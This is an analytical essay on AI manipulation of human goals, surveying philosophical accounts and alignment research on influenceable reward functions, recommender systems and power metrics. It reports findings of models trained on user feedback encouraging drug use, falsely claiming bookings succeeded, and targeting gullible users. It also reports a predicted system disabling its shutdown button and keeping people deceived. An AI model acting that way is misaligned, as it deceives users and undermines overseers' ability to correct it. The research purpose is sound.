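Massimo Renzo suggests that manipulators use a person's reason rather than bypass it. They interfere with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that those efforts fall short. This fits Iago, who needs Othello to draw conclusions from a misplaced handkerchief. But we then have to say which reasons matter. Ben has a reason to eat what he enjoys and another to eat what is healthy, and Ana could help him respond to one while distracting him from the other.

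Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. It typically works by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. For example, more patients seem to agree to an operation when they hear that 90% of people survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who picked the first wording to get a patient's agreement would be influencing the patient in a way the patient probably wouldn't notice.

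A teenager who openly nags for a new phone is a difficult case for this account, because neither the goal nor the method is hidden. Guilt trips can be just as open, which is why *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good sign of manipulation but not a reliable one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defends the link between covertness and manipulation, arguing that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. That seems wrong about the parent who gives in to the nagging, because saying no was still an acceptable option.

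Hiding an influence seems to make it stronger. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some of them saw notices that identified its tactics and hidden incentives, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards its objective. Some of this difference may have come from general distrust, which the experiment can't rule out because it didn't test similar warnings about an honest chatbot.

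### Trickery and pressure

*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls Robert Noggle's 1996 trickery account the most influential one. Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of those standards. Iago again fits well, because he both lies to Othello and makes him jealous without cause.

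Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation depends on which beliefs and desires are really faulty or on which ones the influencer thinks are faulty. Suppose Ana believes the fish is stale and tells Ben that it is fresh, but the cook has just replaced it with a fresh one. She meant to give him a false belief but gave him a true one. She manipulated him according to Noggle's 1996 account, which uses the influencer's standards, but not according to accounts that use what is really faulty. Faults in desires are harder to judge than faults in beliefs. We can check whether the fish is fresh, but to call Ben's wish for fish faulty we would have to know what he has reason to want, which is close to the problem Lukes had with real interests.

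Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. One example is a credit card company that advertises a low introductory rate next to pictures of happy, elegant shoppers. He deliberately leaves "sufficiently" open, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether someone was manipulated. He also admits in a footnote that some judgements are properly automatic, such as immediate attraction to certain foods. It is therefore unclear how much reflection a person must encourage when recommending a dish to someone who has never reflected on their own tastes.

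Sunstein has since moved closer to Noggle. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he calls manipulation a form of trickery. But his example, a mock plea about how crushed he will be if people don't like his book, is a guilt trip, which depends at least as much on pressure as on trickery.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King drew attention to pressure short of coercion in their work on medical consent. They describe a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best and could refuse it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. This kind of pressure explains nagging and sulking well, but explains little of how Iago manipulates Othello. Most philosophers who write about it say only that *some* manipulation is pressure.

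Pressure is also the only form that shows up in a count of options. Suppose Ana threatens to stop being Ben's friend unless he has the fish. Before the threat, he could have any of the three lunches and either keep the friendship or end it, which makes six combinations. After the threat, he can't keep the friendship if he has soup or rice, so four combinations are left. If these combinations are his possible goals, his score on the human power metric drops from 2.58 bits to 2.

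It is hard to say what trickery and pressure have in common. Joel Rudinow listed them as alternatives, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. In 2025 Noggle proposed that both work by getting people to make mistakes. A trick gives them a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and pressure makes them act against their own better judgement. But Ben might give in to pressure without making a mistake, if he reasonably decides that a friend matters more than a bowl of soup. Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation can't be defined, because cases of it resemble each other in various ways and to various degrees, with no sharp boundary.

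### What would an observer have to see?

Carroll and colleagues reviewed proposals for how to recognize manipulation by AI systems and sorted them under four headings: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Developers can look for this incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and checking whether any path runs from the system's outputs, through the user's state of mind, to its reward. A video recommender rewarded for watch time has such a path, because its recommendations can change what users want later, which affects how much they watch. To draw the diagram, developers must know the whole training setup, and it is often unclear what the diagram should include. A system with this incentive may also not act on it. A language model can learn manipulation from novels without any reward for it.

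Covertness may be harder to check than it looks. We could ask users whether they knew what the system was doing, but they may be wrong about how it works, and the question itself may put the idea in their heads.

To find harm, we have to compare how someone is with how she would otherwise have been and judge which is better. Even a clear answer may not settle whether she was manipulated. When a government registers people as organ donors unless they opt out, many more people are registered, mostly through inertia. That is good for patients, but it may still bypass the donors' own deliberation. Manipulation is also not always wrong. Few people would object if an interrogator played on a captured terrorist's feelings to find a bomb.

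Some researchers avoid this judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that puts maths exercises in the best order for learning would then count as manipulating its pupils, since its purpose is to change what they believe.

Intent is the feature that researchers have defined most exactly. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines an outcome as intended if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still light the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

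This gives us a test that depends only on behaviour. To find out whether Ana praises the fish to make Ben want it, we can watch what she does on days when he already wants it. If she keeps quiet on those days, that is evidence that she meant to change his mind. If she praises it just as warmly, she may just enjoy talking about fish.

Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They instructed it to get a user to say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana straight away, but kept going when the user mentioned an apple. So by this test, it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

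Another trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated a French text with instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Although a chatbot is easy to rerun, it is hard to change one fact in a conversation without changing anything else.

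Even a perfect test of intent wouldn't separate manipulation from good service. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that gets a reward whenever a user watches something. It can show her videos she likes or addictive ones. In both cases it intends her to watch, because if she were going to watch regardless, it could show her anything.

Deception is easier to separate from honest influence because it involves a false belief. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition from earlier work by Ward and others. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. Belief is again defined by behaviour, so an agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after seeing that the claim was true, and would act differently after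 seeing that it was false.

In one of their games, a player is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise. The player earns 2 points for avoiding an attack, and 1 more for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. An opponent who can't see the player's type attacks anyone who retreats. A weak player would get only 1 point for retreating, so it bluffs by defending and gets 2. The bluff counts as deception because the opponent holds off, just as it would if it had seen that the player was strong, and the weak player intended that decision, since it would have retreated and collected 3 points if the opponent were certain to hold off anyway.

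A program can check all this in a game small enough for it to try every possibility, but perhaps not in a realistic one. Experiments by Sahbane and colleagues also show why blocking all influence isn't enough. When they trained a player as if it had no effect on the other player's decision, it stopped bluffing. But in a second game, where it could score only by influencing the other player, it learned nothing. It did learn to report honestly when a checker rejected only the deceptive strategies. A lie and a lesson can appear as the same arrow in a causal diagram, so the diagram's structure alone can't show which influence is legitimate.

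In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measure two things that researchers can observe in a real conversation: how often a model uses manipulative cues, and how far people's beliefs and behaviour change. They call the second measure persuasive efficacy, because some of the change may come from honest persuasion. In their studies of 10,101 people, more frequent cues didn't consistently go with greater persuasive efficacy. So researchers can't tell from these two measures how much of a person's change of mind was due to manipulation.

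### The four cases

The table shows which cases count as manipulation on each account. The last row covers only deception.

| Account | Selective argument | Flattery | Default | Long education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | Only in the loose sense | Largely | In the early years |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if he thinks Ana is being even-handed | No, he sees through it | Partly, as he sees the tick but may not know why it is there | Only while he is too young to notice |
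| Trickery | Yes, if he expects to enjoy the fish | Yes, if it makes him unduly proud | No, unless he takes the tick for advice | No, if what they teach is sound |
| Pressure | No | No | Hardly | Some, through praise |
| Too little reflection | Probably | Yes | Disputed | Unclear at five, no at fifteen |
| Causal definition of deception | Yes, if he expects to enjoy the fish | No, he doesn't believe her | No | No |

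The selective argument shows that a manipulator can stick to the truth. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real crashes. On the causal definition, the result depends on what Ben concludes. If he concludes that he will enjoy the fish, Ana has deceived him without saying anything false. If bones never cross his mind either way, he may have no false belief, though he would have chosen soup if she had mentioned them. But people who argue for something always select, and we don't object when a barrister does it, because everybody in court expects it. (Economists have worked out how far someone can move a listener just by choosing which evidence to disclose.)

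People often defend defaults by saying that something has to come first on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people, and who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. He isn't excused just because he had to bump into someone. The canteen manager has even less of an excuse, because the app could leave every box empty. Sunstein, however, thinks that nudges, which include many defaults, are generally not manipulative. Whoever is right, the tick changes what Ben eats but not what he wants, though his wants may change as he gets used to fish.

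Ben's education probably changed his wants far more than anything Ana said, yet it looks the least manipulative of the four. The early years are hard to judge, since a five-year-old can't reflect much on the fish he is served. It seems to matter that his teachers later gave him the means to question what they had taught him, which he could have used to turn against fish. A school that taught him never to doubt his teachers would look much worse, even if he ended up with the same tastes.

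Intent doesn't separate these cases. In every one of them, somebody meant Ben to eat fish or to like it.

### A kind of power or a way of using it?

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a means of getting someone to do what they weren't initially inclined to do. On this view, it is one of several ways to exercise power over someone. A doctor whose patients trust her, for example, can change what they want by telling them the truth. People also often resort to manipulation because they have little power. Children do it when they have no other way to get what they want, and some writers consider it a normal response to imprisonment.

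A measure of power over people's wants should therefore include the influence of the honest doctor and the teacher. Including it doesn't imply that they dominate anyone, because Lukes came to treat domination as only one kind of power.

Still, honesty usually limits how much power someone has. Suppose Ben leaves his desk wanting soup, and the only good reasons to change his mind favour fish. If Ana uses only good reasons, she can get him to take fish by giving them, or leave him with soup by keeping quiet. With two possible outcomes, her POWER over his lunch is 2/3. If she is also willing to flatter or mislead him, she can get him to take rice as well, and her POWER rises to 3/4. But lunch is mostly a matter of taste, and on many days there are good reasons to choose any of the three dishes. On those days Ana can have the full 3/4 without manipulating him, but a measure that left out honest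 influence would give her 1/2, the same as someone Ben never listens to.

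## What does a system do if its objective ignores its influence on goals?

Ana praised the fish because she wanted Ben to eat it. An AI system can have an incentive to influence people in this way even if nobody plans it. For example, a video recommender rewarded for watch time can earn more reward by changing what its users want.

Common training methods hide this possibility because they assume that each person has one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear which instruction the assistant should follow. The problem gets worse if developers trained it to maximise her future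 satisfaction. It may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well, in which case she would eat badly and be truly satisfied.

### A model in which goals can change

Their dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP in the literature) extends the Markov decision process. It has five components:

- the states of the world
- the person's possible cognitive states, each written θ (theta), which cover anything that affects her evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and moods
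- the actions open to the AI system
- the probabilities of the next state and the next θ, given the present ones and the system's action
- a reward function for every θ

The transition probabilities let the system's actions change the person as well as the world. Each reward function assigns a value to every event, including events that happen when the person is in a different cognitive state. Alice's reward function when she wants to be healthy therefore assigns a value to fast food she would enjoy later, when she is no longer worried about her health.

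These five components don't determine which reward function should count, so developers have to choose by giving the system an objective to maximise.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories at each step (say, each day) or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist the next day. If it does nothing, he is his original self. The original Bob gives +10 to a day without conspiracy theories and −100 to a day with them, even if he would be a believer by then. The converted Bob gives −100 to a day without them and +100 to a day with them. Starting from the original Bob, three days add up as follows:

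| What the system does | Judged by the original Bob | Judged by the converted Bob | Judged by Bob as he is each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shows them | +30 | −300 | +30 |
| Always shows them | −300 | +300 | +100 |

The original Bob and the converted Bob disagree completely about what the system should do. Carroll and colleagues call a model normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, as is the case here.

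The last column is for a system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, scoring each day by what he wants that day. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he hates them on the first day, which scores −100, and likes them from the second day on, which scores 100 a day. Over two days, converting him scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three days, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30. Over any horizon longer than two days, the system's best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-run engagement have nearly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

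They also prove a more general result for models with two reward functions where the change is permanent. If a person would give a higher long-run average reward after the change than she ever could without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her. Something similar could happen to a whole population. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that less diverse preferences might be easier to satisfy, which could give a system an incentive to manipulate people into agreeing with each other.

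Adding up the last column assumes that a point from the original Bob is worth the same as a point from the converted one, and philosophers dispute whether we can compare a person's different selves like this. So even if the ratings are accurate, the higher total doesn't establish that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Each Bob also has a reason to exaggerate his ratings. Over ten days, converting Bob scores 800 and leaving him alone scores 100, so the original Bob would have to rate the first exposure below −800 to protect himself. The converted Bob could then inflate his own ratings in response, and there is no natural point at which the two would stop.

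### Judging by the goals he started with

One repair is to judge every policy by the person's initial reward function, so that the system gets no credit for making him easier to please. This protects the original Bob, who rates the two policies at +30 and −300.

But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when developers learned his reward function, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories every day and to bring him back if he drifts away from them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his reward function from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same. A therapy chatbot with this objective could likewise keep encouraging the unhealthy thoughts that a patient endorsed when he signed up.

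A system that judges outcomes by a person's initial goals can even push him away from those goals. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. The best policy according to his initial ambition is to make him a poet and keep him one. But living as a poet turns him against it. He would then rate every further step at −10, and the assistant would still urge him on because it ignores his current rating.

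### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluation counts. The table shows the best policy under each. In every case, Bob starts as his original self, and the system plans more than two steps ahead unless the objective limits it to one step.

| Whose evaluation counts | Name of the objective | Converts Bob? | Pushes Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
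| The present self | Real-time reward | Yes | No |
| The present self, one step ahead only | Myopic reward | No | Yes |
| The final self | Final reward | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| The initial self | Initial reward | No | Yes |
| The self he would have been without the system | Natural shifts reward | No | Yes |
| The present self, if his goals develop as they would without the system | Constrained real-time reward | No | No |
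| One self that somebody has chosen | Privileged reward | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Every possible self | ParetoUD | No | No |

**The present self.** A myopic system has no incentive to convert Bob for what he would give it later, but it also ignores later costs. If clickbait wins a click today and makes the user distrust the recommendations tomorrow, a myopic recommender will choose clickbait. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon can remove the incentive to use clickbait, but it can also create an incentive to change what users want.

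**The final self.** This objective is attractive because people often understand their lives better in retrospect, but it ignores the original Bob's objections, so converting him scores higher even if there is only one step (+100 against +10). With Derek, the best policy is to keep him a poet until the last step and then let him stop. Presumably he then regains his old ambition and approves of a life he disliked while living it. Carroll and colleagues think this objective resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. People judge an answer after reading it, so a model can get its answer preferred by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

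The natural shifts objective uses the reward functions a person would have had if the system had done nothing, though finding out what those are is a separate problem. This avoids lock-in, because people change even without the system's influence. But Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the system still pushes him. The constrained version solves this by forbidding any policy that changes how his goals develop, but that would also forbid a good deal of teaching and therapy.

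Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, suggested using what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can observe that version of a person, so somebody has to decide what it would want. Choosing one version's goals also doesn't rule out influencing the person away from them, as would happen to Derek if we privileged his ambition.

**Every possible self.** Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"). A policy passes only if every reward function the person could have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one possible self without making it worse for another. For Bob, only inaction passes, because the original Bob would rate the other policy at −300. The same would happen wherever a person's possible selves disagree enough.

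ParetoUD does permit some influence, as in the example of Charlie, who wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. By making him anxious about dehydration, an AI system can get him to aim for three and so drink two. All his possible selves rate this as at least as good as doing nothing, so the system frightens him. Carroll and colleagues describe the result as hard to assess. The method would be questionable under many accounts of manipulation, but it affects the objective only through how Charlie's possible selves score the outcome.

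### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being left alone +10 and a nudge −100. A nudge energises her, and she then rates nudges +100 and being left alone −100. Once energised, she even endorses being nudged at times when she is tired and doesn't want it.

Diana's case has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's. Yet many people who would want the recommender to leave Bob alone would want the trainer to nudge Diana. An objective that uses only the structure of the model has to treat them alike. Under real-time or final reward, the system nudges Diana and converts Bob. Under initial reward or ParetoUD, it leaves both as they are. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a right answer, it may be impossible to recover it from the model.

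One could object that the model leaves out important facts. The conspiracy theories may be false, and Diana may have hired a trainer because she knows how she behaves when she's on the couch. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they answer that developers learn reward functions from what people say and do, and could easily learn the same numbers in both cases. Developers could choose a suitable objective by hand for two small examples, but not for a social media feed, which might influence a user's hobbies, holidays and politics all at once.

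Adding facts to the model therefore helps only someone who already knows which facts make influence legitimate. The philosophers who disagree about flattery and selective arguments disagree about which facts those are.

### Caveats and replies

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how they change, which no real system does. They think this strengthens their case, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. Their tiny examples are enough to prove that each objective *can* go wrong or become too cautious, but they don't show how often that would happen in practice. In the model, Bob also can't object directly to being changed and can only give low scores to the days on which it happens. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score the change itself.

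They doubt a perfect objective exists but are more hopeful about acceptable ones. People manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that serving the preferences a person would have if she were better informed only partly solves the problem. This approach deals with changes that come from new information, but leaves open how to help someone whose informed preferences themselves change, for example because she has chosen to become a different sort of person.

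Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real settings. They consider influence on preferences unavoidable and not bad in itself, so they would let a system pursue a person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper values. Another, called reflective endorsement, restricts how dissatisfied she may be when she looks back at the end.

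The second of these has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob, once converted, would look back with satisfaction. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences at all, which could protect him. But somebody would have to set the limit, and one tight enough to protect Bob would also stop Diana's trainer, unless it depended on something other than the size of the change.

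### Protecting people's power instead

A system could avoid this problem by trying to increase people's power instead of trying to satisfy anyone. Heitzig and Potham propose that AI systems should do this, with power measured by their metric. The system would maximise "softly", favouring actions that lead to more power but not always choosing them, in case the metric misses something important. In one version of the rule, an action worth one extra bit is 2^β times as likely to be chosen, where β sets how strongly the system maximises. With β at 5, the value from their simulation, it is 32 times as likely.

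They work out what such a system would do in some simple situations, and much of it sounds like what a good assistant would do. It would offer the error-prone chooser only about 19 options, the number at which her score peaked. It would make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what to expect. It would also confirm commands before acting. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10 percent of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1 percent. If the system obeys at once, the person's capability for either of two goals is about 0.89. Asking once for confirmation raises it to 0.96, and asking a second time would lower it slightly.

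A less comfortable prediction is that the system would usually let people pause it but disable a button that destroys it, since destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. If it considered itself useful enough, it might disable the pause button as well.

The system might also mislead people about each other, as with the two fishermen. Suppose the truth would lead them to overfish, leaving each with 1 bit of power, while their false fear of retaliation leaves each with 2 bits. When Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores, they give extra weight to whoever has the least power. With their 2025 setting for that weight, the total is 0 bits if the fishermen know the truth and 1 bit if they don't. If nothing else is at stake and β is 5, the system is 32 times as likely to keep them deceived as to tell them the truth.

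The penalty that Heitzig and Potham suggest for such false expectations would prevent this only if it exceeded the 1 bit that the deception gains. The penalty would also encourage the system to share its predictions with people. But it covers only beliefs about how others will behave, so it wouldn't apply to a lie about damp in a house. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that such deception is undesirable, since the system would deceive people only when doing so increases human power overall. This assumes that the metric captures everything people lose by being deceived.

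Their papers don't analyse what the system would do to people's goals. It wouldn't share the recommender's reason for converting Bob, because its metric doesn't depend on what he actually wants. For the same reason, the metric wouldn't penalise the system if the quickest way to give people more options also changed what they cared about.

Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the system gradually learns people's actual goals and gives those goals more weight. This would make the system more helpful but would also bring back the incentive to change what people want. Once the weights depend on what Ben wants, the system can raise his score by getting him to want whatever is easiest to provide.

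The idea has so far been tested in a small simulated grid with one human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the system learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told where the human wanted to go. There was nobody else for the system to mislead the human about, so the experiment couldn't test the prediction about deception.

### Language models trained on user feedback

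*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests the worry about satisfaction scores on language models. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards answers the simulated users had liked and away from answers those users had disliked.

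Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in four settings. When users said they badly wanted to do something destructive, such as take drugs, the model learned to encourage them. When a booking failed, it learned to report success, since users couldn't see the error. It learned to agree with even the most extreme political opinions. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to go ahead. Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large, also behaved worse after this training.

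Only the last of these settings is close to what Ana did on the stairs, because its users arrived undecided and the model influenced their choice. In the drug and politics settings, the model mostly endorsed what users already wanted or believed. The conversations were also only one or two turns long, too short for the gradual conversion in Bob's example. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm.

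They then made the users more realistic. In the drug conversations, only 2 percent of users would reward harmful encouragement, and their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to tell users apart when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. This behavior would barely change an average over all users, and the model showed no difference from the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

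Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's test scores. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, and it stopped the lies about bookings. But the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Customers might never notice this influence on their plans, whereas they would eventually have discovered a lie about a booking.

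Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they concede that some were unrealistic. They cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which training on feedback taught models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. That study supports the general mechanism, though it concerns false beliefs about answers rather than changed goals.

Later work makes the setting look less hypothetical. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, and that OpenAI disclosed a problem with sycophancy in 2025. It also shows that users can influence the model, since a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model pass false information on to everyone else. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, report that misalignment also emerges when language models compete for an audience, where the reward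 again comes from people the model can influence.

Personalisation could make the targeting easier, since a model that stores information about its users can use it to identify who is gullible. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours personalisation, warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' preferences towards its own objectives while appearing to serve their wishes. The paper presents this as a possibility and doesn't claim to have measured it.

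Developers have also begun to test directly for manipulation, which general tests for sycophancy and toxicity don't do. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues extend tests that Google published with its Gemini 3 Pro model, and cover public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. They don't compare versions of a model trained with and without user feedback, so they can't show whether that training causes manipulation.

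## Influence compared with what?

Nina rates her support for a charge on driving into the city centre at 30 out of 100. After a month of discussing local politics with an AI assistant, she rates it at 50. Without the assistant, her support would have reached 45, because the newspapers ran stories about traffic all month. A rival company's assistant would have raised it to 60. If she had thought the question through with all the facts, she would have settled on 55.

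| What we compare her 50 with | Her support there | The assistant's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Her view before the month began | 30 | +20 |
| Her view without the assistant | 45 | +5 |
| Her view with the rival assistant | 60 | −10 |
| Her view after full reflection | 55 | −5 |

The baseline is the course we compare someone's actual goals or beliefs with. In this example, the choice of baseline even determines whether we say the assistant made Nina more supportive or less. In real life we would know only the 30 and the 50, and would have to estimate the other figures.

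### Her earlier goals

The simplest baseline is what she wanted at the start. We can ask her then, so we don't have to guess what might otherwise have happened. But using this baseline means crediting the assistant with the 15 points that came from the newspapers.

A before-and-after comparison can also miss influence that did occur. Suppose the assistant steers Nina away from the traffic stories, and she ends the month still at 30 when she would otherwise have reached 45. The comparison would show no influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that this could happen across a whole society. If many people use assistants that take their current preferences as the target, the assistants could anchor people to old values and slow changes already under way. The same comparison would then show very little influence.

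### Her goals without the system

In their work on the dynamic-reward model, Carroll and colleagues use a different baseline, which is how the person's reward function would develop if the system never did anything. They call the probability distribution over these possible developments the natural reward evolution. A system influences the person if its policy leads to a different distribution. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person.

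This definition covers the whole course of Nina's goals, so if her support shot up to 80 and then fell back to 45, that would count as influence even though she ended where she would have been anyway. But because the definition compares probabilities, it can miss influence. Suppose Ben wants soup on wet days and fish on dry ones, and each day is equally likely to be wet or dry. If Ana always talks him into the other dish, he still wants soup on a random half of days. The probabilities are the same as before, so by this definition Ana has no influence, even though she changes what Ben wants every day.

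The inaction baseline is attractive partly because developers don't have to decide which preferences are good. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use it for "delicate state", meaning any part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, for which it is hard to write down a goal and easy to do harm on purpose. They score each action as if the delicate state were what it would have been under a default action. A video recommender trained this way would be scored on how well a film suits the tastes Nina would have had anyway, so changing her tastes would not raise its score.

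It might still change them by accident. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a state is stable.

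Experiments also can't determine these scores for effects that take more than one step. Tonight's film may affect both what the site offers Nina tomorrow and what she likes. To calculate the score, we would need the site's offers to be as if she had watched the film and her tastes to be as if she hadn't, and no experiment can arrange that.

Inaction is also often hard to define. A social media feed, for example, has to show something. Researchers who study whether feed algorithms amplify certain posts usually compare the algorithm's feed with one that shows the newest posts first, but some compare it with random posts, another algorithm or no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction in one of their examples and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They still find the idea of inaction useful for theory, but advise extra caution where it is hard to define.

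We also have to decide when the inaction starts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the social network X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off changed these figures by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance.

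Gauthier and colleagues explain part of the difference by what users did while the algorithm was on. It led them to follow conservative activists, and they went on following them after it was off. So the algorithm's influence looks like almost nothing if we compare it with stopping today, and like several points if we compare it with never having started. (The two groups had different feeds before the study, so they may also have differed in other ways. Neither switch changed which party people identified with.)

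### Her goals under a policy we trust

If a feed must show something, we can compare it with one we have some reason to trust. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, call the changes that such a baseline allows "safe shifts". They list a few that seem unlikely to be harmful, without trying to say which changes are good, and treat a large departure from them as a reason to investigate.

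They first train a model on records of what users saw and clicked, and use it to infer how each user's preferences developed. Then they simulate the same users with a new recommender. Finally, they value each item a simulated user chooses both by her preferences under the new recommender and by those she would have had under the trusted policy. If an item is worth 8 by the first and 3 by the second, it adds 5 to the measured shift. The measure misses any change in her taste for items the recommender never shows her.

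In one study of recommender systems, the researchers used two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would develop if a recommender showed her random items. The random items were a rough substitute for what they wanted to know, which was how people's tastes develop when they can see and consider everything on offer. The researchers then trained a recommender to score well by both baselines and by the preferences the user would develop while using it, with equal weight on all three.

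| How we value what users chose | Recommender that plans one step ahead | Recommender that plans further ahead | Recommender that plans further ahead, trained to avoid shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their present preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their preferences after random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Shift from the random baseline (first row minus third) | 3.70 | 8.58 | 0.71 |

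The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement, but by either baseline, the items its users chose had zero or negative value to them. The extra training almost removed the shift and reduced engagement by about 30 percent. The recommenders ranked in the same order when the researchers inferred preferences from clicks instead of looking them up in the simulation.

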